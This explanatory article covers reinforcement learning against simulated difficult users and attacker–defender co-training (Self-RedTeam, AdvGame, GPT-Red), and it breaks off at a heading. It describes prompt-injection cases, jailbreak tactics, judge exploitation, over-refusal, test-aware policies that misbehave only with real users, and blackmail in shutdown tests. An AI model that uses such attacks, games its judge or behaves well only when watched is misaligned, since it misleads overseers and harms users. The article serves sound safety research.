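# Reinforcement learning against simulated adversarial and edge-case users: design and failure modes

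## What training against simulated difficult users involves

Reinforcement learning against simulated difficult users trains a language model through practice conversations with a second language model. The second model plays a person who is hard to deal with, such as someone trying to get dangerous instructions, someone in a mental-health crisis, or a bank customer who won't say what they want. A judge scores each conversation, and training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

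Difficult users turn up rarely in ordinary training data, and practising on real ones would be slow and sometimes cruel. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on building more realistic simulated users, argues more generally that tests with live users take time and money and may expose people to a system that works badly, while simulated users let developers work through edge cases systematically. The paper also points out that simulated users who behave unlike real ones fail to reveal a system's faults during development, so the system does well in simulation and poorly with people.

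### The training loop

Each round begins with a choice of scenario and user. The simulated user is usually a language model with written instructions. The blog post *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* describes typical instructions, which include a goal, such as exchanging size 6 shoes for size 7, and a manner, such as being concise. An edge-case user is one the developer picks because such people are rare, hostile, vulnerable or hard to serve. The instructions for an edge-case user also describe the difficulty. The simulated user and the model being trained then talk for anywhere from one exchange to several dozen.

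When the conversation ends, the judge scores it, and this score is the reward. The judge may be another language model that follows a marking guide, or a program that checks whether the shoes were actually exchanged. It need not be the model that played the user. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy of the model being trained, which is how likely that model is to give each possible reply in each situation. The update makes replies that earned more reward more likely, and the next round starts. The method's main appeal is that nobody has to write down the right answer. This also causes problems, because the update strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, whether or not the developer intended it.

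*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) describes a small banking system with all of these parts. It trains a support agent with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against a simulated customer with 7 billion. The customer has one of 78 purposes, which the agent never sees. The agent must work out from the conversation which of six software tools to call. A customer who mentions something odd on a statement, for example, may want to dispute a charge or only to see recent transactions.

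The agent earns 1 point for choosing the right tool and loses 1 for a wrong one, or 1.5 for one it has made up. It also loses 1.2 points for skipping the identity check and 1.8 for never calling the needed tool. At the end, a judge, also a 7-billion-parameter model, adds or subtracts up to 2 points for the quality of the whole conversation. The simulated customer's main reward rises when the agent picks the wrong tool and falls when the agent picks the right one. The customer is also rewarded for sounding real and penalised for stating its purpose outright.

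Because its errors directly affect training, Narayanan and colleagues first compared the judge with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 38 conversations. At identifying whether the customer's problem was resolved, the judge scored 0.807 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.821, where 1 is perfect. The judge scored 1.0 at detecting facts the agent had invented. These results are somewhat reassuring, but 38 conversations is a small sample for validating a training signal.

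Training then alternated between the two sides. After each match of 180 conversations, the weaker side trained on a mixture of its failures (70%) and successes (30%) while its opponent stayed frozen. The agent's win rates over five matches were 0.59, 0.68, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.62. They rose after the agent trained and fell after the customer did, although the authors treat differences below about 0.10 as directional only. The customer also developed a tactic that nobody had specified. Despite the penalty for naming its purpose, it opened directly more often as training went on, and hid the request among merchant names, amounts and circumstantial detail.

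Narayanan and colleagues tested whether the agent's learning generalized by using twelve scenarios held out of training. The agent's choice of tool rose from 75% correct to 100%, and the share of conversations that met every requirement rose from 25% to 50%, or from three scenarios to six. Outright failures stayed at 33%. When the trained agent fell short, it had picked the right tool but made mistakes in procedure or conversation quality. The agent therefore improved most on the skill that the reward specified most clearly. These results come from simulated customers, and the agent was not tested with live ones.

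### Hostile, vulnerable and uncooperative users

Difficult users differ in what they need from a model, so a judge that applies one standard to all of them will train the wrong behaviour for some.

Hostile users want something the model should not give, or simply want to abuse it. Anthropic reports that in simulated conversations where users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after repeated refusals, its Claude Opus 4 model tended to end the conversation when it was able to. A model should refuse a harmful request as firmly on the tenth attempt as on the first, while still answering legitimate requests. A model can score perfectly against attackers by refusing everything, and a judge that evaluates only conversations with attackers cannot penalise this over-refusal.

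Refusal is no longer the safe default when the user is vulnerable. Someone who mentions suicide may be in danger, or may be a novelist or a researcher, and the model often cannot tell from one message. In a December 2025 account of its work on user wellbeing, Anthropic says it checks whether the model, over a whole conversation, asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both over-refusing and over-sharing. Single messages make a poor test because they can hide differences between models that appear in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that carried clear risk, and its successor Opus 4.5 to 98.6%, but over multi-turn conversations the figures were 56% and 86%.

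Warmth also conflicts with candour when a model talks to these users. Anthropic had its models take over old conversations, some of which had already drifted into flattery or agreement with a user's delusions. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that stressed pushback, which in its tests could feel excessive to the user. A developer who writes a guide for grading conversations with vulnerable users has to decide how to balance warmth and candour, and the trained policy will reflect that decision.

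Uncooperative users mean no harm and may not be distressed. They withhold facts, change their minds, or decline to be persuaded, like the customer in the banking system. The model usually has no reason to refuse their requests. It should ask for the information it needs, follow the required procedure, and finish the task. If the user hears the model's case and still declines, the model should accept that. Good behaviour with these users is the easiest for a program to check, because it has a clear outcome, such as whether a bank transfer went to the right account.

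### Names and origins

The practice has no settled name. Narayanan and colleagues call theirs co-evolutionary training. In a 2025 conference paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues write of reinforcement learning with "simulated user feedback". Others use the terms adversarial training, automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its failures) or self-play. These terms are not quite interchangeable, because "adversarial" describes an attacker reasonably well but doesn't suit a person in crisis.

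Simulated users are older than large language models. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) cites work from 2002 that used reinforcement learning to train dialogue systems against simulated users based on statistical patterns. Simulated users based on hand-written rules followed a few years later, and two projects from 2022 introduced adversarial ones.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes training one language model to draw offensive replies from another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions for the chatbot, and a smaller model estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. Without any training for this task, the question-writer produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The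 researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for questions whose replies were rated more likely to be offensive, and the rate rose above 40%.

The attacker kept repeating one kind of question that worked. Some 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A stronger penalty for departing from its original way of writing kept the attacker's questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries. A chatbot trained only against the attacker with the weaker penalty would mostly learn to be careful about invisibility. Perez and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot, but proposed doing so, or training both models jointly, as future work.

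Gopher also played a user who subtly tried to provoke the chatbot over up to sixteen turns, and the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. This simulated hostile user was much like those used today, but it was used only for testing.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Human contractors searched for sentences describing injuries that the classifier let through. The researchers retrained it on these in three rounds, first using sentences written by hand, then machine paraphrases of those, and finally rewrites made with a tool that suggested word substitutions. The work did not involve conversation or reinforcement learning. The researchers had also tried to train a language model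 as the attacker, without success.

After the adversarial rounds, a contractor needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. On ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the rounds.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published that September, was less positive about the result. One team member had needed about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team suspected, but did not test, that much of the measured gain came from the classifier "recognizing telltale signs" of the contractors' attacks and becoming more cautious only when those signs appeared. Many contractors had reused the same simple tactics, and the researchers had updated the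 model only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. They thought more frequent updates would have forced the contractors to write attacks that looked more like ordinary text. Co-training goes further by updating attacker and defender in the same run.

### Two policies with nearly the same reward

A hypothetical example shows how damaging it could be for a policy to recognise simulated users. Suppose two policies train against simulated users in scenarios that offer some temptation to behave badly. Policy A always behaves well. Policy B behaves well when it recognises that the user is simulated and badly otherwise.

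Set the reward for good behaviour at zero. Bad behaviour brings a gain *g*, perhaps because it pleases the user or saves effort, but the judge catches it with probability *c* and then subtracts a penalty *L*. On average, then, one instance of bad behaviour is worth *g* − *cL*. If B recognises a share *d* of the simulated users, it misbehaves with the remaining 1 − *d*, so its average reward is (1 − *d*)(*g* − *cL*). A's average is zero, and A's advantage in training is the difference:

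$$(1-d)(cL-g)$$

With a good judge (*c* = 0.9), a penalty *L* = 1 and a gain *g* = 0.2, A leads B by 0.7 per conversation when B recognises no simulated users (*d* = 0), so training strongly favours A. When B recognises 98% of simulated users, the lead shrinks to 0.014, a fiftieth of that. B still misbehaves with practically all real users, because they are not simulated, but the reward now barely separates it from A.

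The obvious fixes have little effect. A perfect judge would raise the 0.014 to 0.016, and doubling the penalty would raise it to 0.032. Worse, B can also increase its reward by getting better at recognizing simulated users. Starting from *d* = 0, where B's average reward is −0.7, misbehaving one percentage point less or recognizing one percentage point more of the simulated users raises that average by the same 0.007.

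B can recognise simulated users without scheming. Its good behaviour may simply depend on a feature that simulated users have and real people lack, such as a stock phrase or an oddly tidy life story. Redwood suspected this of its injury classifier, a small model incapable of scheming. Recognition can be more literal in current systems, and models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 have explicitly said that they were being tested.

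It does not follow that training will produce B. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, helps to explain why. It treats reinforcement learning as a selection process in which patterns inside the model gain influence when they lead to rewarded actions. Quite different motivations can lead to the same rewarded actions. When reward does not decide between them, the outcome depends on other factors, such as the model's earlier inclinations and what is simplest to learn, and these may well favour A. The essay suggests that many current models probably finish training without certain tricks that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. The 0.014 therefore measures how weakly the reward would push against B once it had arisen, not how likely B is to arise.

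A held-out test can be more demanding, but only if it differs from training in whatever B relies on. If the developer writes new scenarios but keeps the same simulated user, B will still recognise 98% of the scenarios, and a test of twelve (the number in the banking study) would show no misbehaviour nearly four times in five.

A model trained on simulated scenarios can do well on similar tests and still misbehave in different situations. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests that give a model a fictional chance to misbehave, for example by sabotaging a rival AI or blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Training on prompts very similar to the tests cut the blackmail rate significantly but did not improve results on a broader held-out assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this type, but it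 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training.

This doesn't show that any model recognized the test. Learning the lesson too narrowly would produce the same numbers, and some of the training used worked examples instead of a reward. But narrow learning is enough to produce a policy like B. Training on less similar material worked better. Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. This model matched the best result from the look-alike scenarios with about 1/28 of the data, and did better on an older version of the broad assessment.

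## Self-RedTeam and AdvGame: attacker and defender trained together

A model trained to refuse a fixed set of attack prompts often still complies with slightly different ones. One remedy is co-training, in which the attacker also keeps learning and has to look for a new weakness whenever the defender fixes an old one. Two research systems, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, do this. Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles and gives the roles exactly opposite goals, while AdvGame uses two models whose goals are only partly opposed.

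### The trouble with fixed opponents

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Self-RedTeam, compared training a defender on a fixed set of requests with training it against an attacker that also learns. Defenders trained on fixed requests soon gave almost no harmful replies during training. The researchers then tested the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model, on jailbreaks from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Jailbreaks are harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's refusals. Before any training, 74% of them drew a harmful reply. Training on fixed requests reduced this to about 51%, while training against a learning attacker instead reduced it to 27%.

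This comparison probably overstates the benefit of co-training. The fixed requests appear to have been plain, unrewritten ones, so the defender trained on them may have done worse simply because it had never seen a disguised request.

Freezing the defender caused a different problem, in that the attacker settled on one trick, much as the question-writer of Perez and colleagues had settled on invisibility. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 of the attacker's attempts into 35 known tactics, and about 86% used the same one, wrapping the request in a detailed setting.

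### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam starts from 26,000 short requests in WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones guard against over-refusal and imitate the form of harmful ones. An example is a request for a program that reads public government files instead of deleting them. Half of each kind go to the defender unchanged, and the rest are seed prompts for the attacker to rewrite. The attacker must make harmful requests harder to recognise without changing their purpose, and make harmless requests look suspicious while keeping them harmless.

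A single model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. In either role, it writes its reasoning in a private passage, then gives a public answer. The opponent and the judge receive only the answer, so the attacker can plan how to disguise its attack without revealing the plan.

The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. These labels determine two rewards. One, of size *h*, depends on whether the reply is harmless. The other, of size *f*, depends on whether the defender was right to refuse or answer.

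| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *f* |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | *h* − *f* |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | *h* + *f* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *f* |

The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. Separate from the zero-sum part, both roles earn a reward for correctly separating their reasoning from their answer, and the attacker earns one when its rewrite stays in the same category, harmful or harmless, as the original.

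This scheme doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so a dull or unhelpful reply to a harmless prompt gets the full reward as long as it is harmless and isn't a refusal. The full recipe therefore combines the game with training the model to imitate 30,000 ordinary answers that the starting model wrote to harmless requests.

Before each update of the shared parameters, the training algorithm compares each output's score only with the scores of other outputs from the same role, attacker or defender. Liu and colleagues found this separation particularly important. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. A run takes 200 steps, or two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 processors.

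### The equilibrium guarantee

The design draws on a result in game theory. Let *x* be the attacker's prompt and *y* the defender's reply, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward. It is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal, and up to 1 for a reply that is both safe and useful. The attacker's policy π<sub>A</sub> tries to make the average reward as low as possible and the defender's policy π<sub>D</sub> tries to make it as high as possible:

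$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\; y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender's reply to any prompt, even one the attacker never sends, has a reward of at least 0, which means that the reply is safe.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that sent only that prompt would reduce the defender's average reward to −1, the lowest possible value. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium would also be −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0 against the same attacker, so the equilibrium defender could improve by switching, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

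The guarantee depends on three conditions that real training may not meet:

- Training has to reach the equilibrium. The theorem describes the endpoint, and as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show that training gets there.
- The attacker has to be able to find any prompt that works. In the proof it can switch to any prompt at all, whereas a real attacker tries only what its training has made likely. A weakness that it never finds puts no pressure on the defender.
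- The judge has to be right. "Safe" in the theorem means that the judge scored the reply as safe, so an equilibrium defender could freely produce any kind of harm that the judge overlooks.

Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem does not rule out a useless model that refuses every prompt. Suppose that for at least one prompt, no reply scores better than a refusal. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses every prompt, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

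In an appendix, Liu and colleagues add restrictions to the game, including that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that the theorem still applies unchanged, but the proof needs a small repair because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. The argument still works if some permitted defender can answer the harmless prompts safely and refuse the harmful ones. This assumes that a model can tell the two apart, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve.

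### What self-play achieved

With the ordinary answers mixed in, Self-RedTeam cut the rate of harmful replies to WildJailbreak attacks from 74% to 37% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the rate fell from 68% to 21%. These are large improvements, but both models are still far from the theorem's endpoint.

During training, the defender's share of harmless replies settled near 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had come close to the safe region the theorem describes. The WildJailbreak results suggest that the attacker may instead have stopped finding weaknesses that other attacks could still exploit.

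Self-play made the models safer with little increase in over-refusal. The Qwen model answered 96.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 99.2%, and Llama answered 93.6%, down from 98.4%. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, both models answered slightly more than before. LLM-LAT, a rival defence, made Llama safer than self-play did on most tests, but Llama then answered only 0.4% of XSTest. Self-play increased over-refusal more in a version of Llama that began with its refusals removed, which answered 80.6% of the suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts, down from 99.2%.

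Without hidden reasoning or the ordinary answers, Llama answered only 52.8% of the suspicious-looking prompts. Adding the reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding the ordinary answers as well raised it to 93.6%. Qwen refused few harmless requests with or without the reasoning.

The evidence that a learning attacker beats fixed training is weaker when both methods include the ordinary answers. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 37% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded after self-play, compared with 51% after fixed training. But on DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a model to adopt an unrestricted persona, fixed training did marginally better in four of the five models tested. Self-play's advantage was therefore clearest on attacks close to the training material, since WildJailbreak also supplied the seed prompts, although the test attacks were held out.

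Liu and colleagues also tested the models against attacks that adapt to the target. In PAIR, a language model keeps refining a prompt in response to the target's replies. PAIR's success rate against the trained 14-billion-parameter model was 10.8%, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, still achieved 66% of its harmful goals, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trains models only on single exchanges, which is a serious gap for a developer worried about persistent users.

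The improvement probably doesn't come from exploiting the judge. GPT-4o and a separate classifier scored the adaptive attacks, and neither had supplied rewards during training. The researchers also trained a Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than when trained with WildGuard.

Self-play also kept the attacks more varied than training against a frozen defender did. The difference was 17.8% in the latest version of the paper and 21.8% in an earlier version. When the attacks were sorted by tactic, the most common tactic accounted for 30% of attacks under self-play and 86% under training against a frozen defender. The "effective number" of tactics, which is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same spread, was 4.6 under self-play and 1.9 with the frozen defender.

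These numbers are less impressive given that just three of the 35 available tactics made up 82% of the self-play attacks. Self-play attacks were also only about 4% more varied than those of the same model before training. Self-play seems mainly to have preserved variety that training against a frozen defender destroys, and to have added little more.

### Two models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both main choices in Self-RedTeam. They argue that training one set of parameters on two opposed objectives entangles them and can lead to degenerate outcomes, such as an attacker that declines to attack. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked must be unsafe as a defender.

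The AdvGame paper also objects to the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender fails, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. The defender would then learn to resist confusion more than manipulation. This objection seems to apply more to a simple reversal of AdvGame's own scoring than to Self-RedTeam as built. WildGuard would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, so a Self-RedTeam attacker that caused it on a harmless prompt would lose.

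AdvGame gives each player its own model and its own reward. Each also pays a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from its starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{att}}]-\beta\,D(\pi_A,\pi_A^{0}),\qquad \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{def}}]-\beta\,D(\pi_D,\pi_D^{0})$$

Here *D* measures how far a policy has moved (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The defender tries to answer harmless seed prompts and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a nearby subject. The attacker tries to get the opposite response in each case, so it benefits from making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish does not help it.

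The judge, a language model, compares outputs instead of scoring them. The attacker rewrites each seed prompt in two ways, and the defender replies twice to each rewrite. The judge picks the better reply in each pair and then the better of the two attacks. An attack that abandons the original request cannot win. Training uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models are unreliable at giving absolute scores, and a model in training can exploit errors in those scores.

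In the idealised version of this game, the defender's best reply to a given prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's policy, which affects only which prompts the defender trains on. The case for co-training therefore depends on whether a learning attacker provides better training prompts than a fixed one.

Paulus and colleagues compared the two systems on smaller models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The first three result columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded or, for PAIR, the percentage of harmful goals that were achieved. The last column shows the percentage of suspicious-looking but harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

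| Model and training | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 98.4 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama, original | 58.6 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 11.5 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 72.8 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 6.4 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 69.9 |

AdvGame did far better on Qwen, though over-refusal rose modestly. On Llama, it resisted PAIR better but DAN worse, and it refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to Llama's weaker attacker, which produced too few of the hard-to-write harmless prompts that provoke refusals. They suggest adding such prompts from other sources.

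The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. AdvGame had a budget of 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 768 processor-hours, while a Self-RedTeam run typically takes 8 to 16. AdvGame's judge for the Qwen runs had 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for WildGuard. Paulus and colleagues also trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam from its public code. Their version answered 72.8% of the harmless prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own. Differences in scoring may account for some of that gap, but Self-RedTeam may still be capable of better results than the Llama rows show.

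### What made the difference

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen. With the full system, 8.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. When the attacker learned only to format its output, and not to attack better, 16.6% succeeded. Training against this attacker thus achieved 53 of the full system's 61 percentage points of improvement over the original model. The attacker still wrote new disguises throughout training, so practice with disguised requests seems to matter more than an opponent that adapts.

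Two other components had larger effects. When the judge scored replies separately instead of comparing them, 30.8% of attacks succeeded. Rewards in that run looked better than in the full system, although they came from a different judge. The researchers think the models had learned to exploit the scores. AdvGame also generates its practice conversations with a running average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes. Without this averaging, 49.5% of attacks succeeded.

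Another variant is the closest test of the objections to Self-RedTeam. It kept separate models and the swapped goals, but used scores and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, instead of paired comparisons. On Qwen, 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench, another set of attacks, the rates were close, at 14.9% for the variant and 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. On Llama, the variant stopped nearly every attack but answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts. Separate models and swapped goals may therefore help, but they don't prevent over-refusal, and nobody has yet tested the effect of shared parameters alone.

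Llama often refuses to attack when it plays the attacker. Liu and colleagues examined 4,527 attempts by their Llama attacker and found refusals in 25% of them, compared with about 0.1% or less for their three Qwen models. They attribute the difference to Llama's known tendency to over-refuse, and point out that the defender improved anyway. AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender, but an ordinary Llama attacker refused there too, so Paulus and colleagues replaced it with a Llama whose refusals had been removed. Because the models were separate, they could do this without also weakening the defender.

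Using one model for both roles is partly a practical choice, since a second model would double the memory needed or complicate the training. Liu and colleagues also want the model to find its own blind spots instead of adapting to an outside attacker's habits. They concede part of the safety objection, since the trained model can still play the attacker, and they recommend extra filters and restricted access before anyone releases it.

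### Unstable training and unreliable judges

Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for co-training, though they did not claim that this would always be so. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, got it to work in a system that they call AdvGRPO. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and judges each one against the group. An attempt with reward *r* gets the adjusted score

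$$\hat{A}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its spread. If every attempt earns the same reward, then none stands out and the model learns nothing from the group.

Co-training can stall at the outset because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. If both players start untrained, the defender soon wins almost every time and the rewards hardly vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first, then alternate between the players every ten steps. They also adjust each type of reward separately before combining them. When they left out the attacker's early training, the average share of successful WildJailbreak attacks rose from 22% to 32%. The size of this effect is uncertain because results varied widely across the three repeat runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

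Training against a larger attacker made the defender safer but less likely to answer harmless prompts. When the attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all barely changed the share of XSTest requests that the model answers. AdvGRPO answered 95.6%, the same as the original Qwen model in the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame answered about 82% in the AdvGame paper's tests, as did the original model. AdvGRPO's higher figure is therefore probably due to a difference in scoring.

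AdvGRPO uses a strong judge, GPT-4.1, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still added simple programmed checks to catch ways of earning reward without doing the task. In longer conversations, attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of persuading the defender to do so, so one check gives such prompts a score of zero. Another gives the defender no reward for answering an English request in a non-Latin script, which would be an easy way to confuse the judge.

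*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge, in turns with the attacker and defender. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a simple refusal and 1 for a reply that is safe and helpful, much like the reward in the equilibrium theorem. The judge learns from the majority verdicts of several other models, which should make it harder to exploit.

This was not enough to make the smaller judges reliable. On 3,000 test replies, the 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 48% to 56% correct and the 8-billion one from 55% to 64%. Only the 14-billion-parameter judge did well, rising from 97% to 98%. Tan and colleagues warn that errors may grow as the three models keep learning from one another. Their defenders became much safer on standard tests and kept their reasoning ability. However, Tan and colleagues did not measure how often the defenders refused harmless requests,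 and all the seed prompts were harmful.

### When the attacks become alike

Even with co-training, the attacker in AdvGRPO came to rely on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why their defender remained weak against DAN, where about a quarter of attacks still succeeded. They tried two ways to encourage the attacker to vary its wording. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied, but the attacker kept using the same main strategy. They propose rewarding new strategies directly.

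The attacker in TriPlay-RL loses reward when a prompt resembles its earlier successes in wording or meaning. Tan and colleagues measured how varied its attacks were with and without this penalty and co-training, with higher scores meaning more variety. The attacker scored 0.588 with both, 0.514 without the penalty, 0.156 without co-training, and 0.004 without either, which means its attacks were nearly all the same. In this system, training against a changing opponent increased variety more than the penalty did.

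The attacker that had narrowed to a single attack had the highest success rate against a weak model, at 98%, compared with 85% for the most varied attacker. Against a stronger Llama model, the varied attacker did better, succeeding 6.6% of the time. The repetitive one succeeded 0.2% of the time according to the results table, or 2.8% according to the text. A developer who looked only at success rates against the weak model would have chosen the attacker least useful for training a defender.

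A defender can also forget defences it learned earlier. *DACE* (2026), a proposal for more varied co-training, identifies this as a second fault alongside the collapse of attack strategies. It argues that ordinary co-training settles into a "shallow equilibrium" that makes the defender look safer than it is. Giving an attacker several opponents can keep it from specialising. TriPlay-RL does this, and OpenAI does it on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (2026). MASP and MIMESIS instead train simulated users to be difficult without attacking.

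## GPT-Red: an attacker used to train OpenAI's production models

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models. OpenAI keeps it in-house and used its attacks to train the GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), which it previewed in June 2026. The smaller co-training studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters and runs of a few hours or days. GPT-Red's training, by contrast, used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, and the *GPT-Red* paper describes the run as the largest safety training run on record.

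### Prompt injection

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. The risk is greatest for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, because they read a lot of text written by strangers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to summarise unread emails. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address, and the agent may obey.

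OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. The system's instructions rank highest, followed by those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and finally tool output. In a direct injection, the attacker, usually acting as the user, writes in the chat to try to override a higher-ranking instruction, such as one to keep a PIN secret. An indirect injection arrives in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else.

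Strictly speaking, only the direct attacker is an adversarial user. In an indirect attack, the user has done nothing wrong and still wants the task done. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious email resists the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

### The Atlas attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described an earlier attacker of this kind, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent built into its Atlas web browser. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harm it was looking for could take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker might learn only at the end whether it had succeeded. Before committing to an attack, the attacker could try it on a simulation of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise. OpenAI gave its attacker access to this reasoning, which outsiders can't see, to improve its chances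 of finding weaknesses first.

In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found, concentrating on those that still worked, and released it to every Atlas user. The post shows that the attacker found serious faults, but it gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and compares it to online scams, which also keep changing.

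GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, also tests and revises its attacks before submitting one. Its attacks extend well beyond the browser to email, calendars, coding tools and images, and it learned alongside a group of defenders. OpenAI started it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and mixed in ordinary training tasks so that it would still follow instructions well. Weaker precursors had already supplied attacks for earlier production models. This began with GPT-5.3 according to the July announcement, but with GPT-5.2 according to the later paper.

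### One round of training

The *GPT-Red* paper divides each round into seven steps:

1. The training system picks a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the group.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a folder. It also tells the attacker what it needs to know, for example the user's last message.
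3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one. The system discards the practice attempts.
4. A mixture of programs and language models checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The system scores both sides. It checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
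7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

### Why the rules are there

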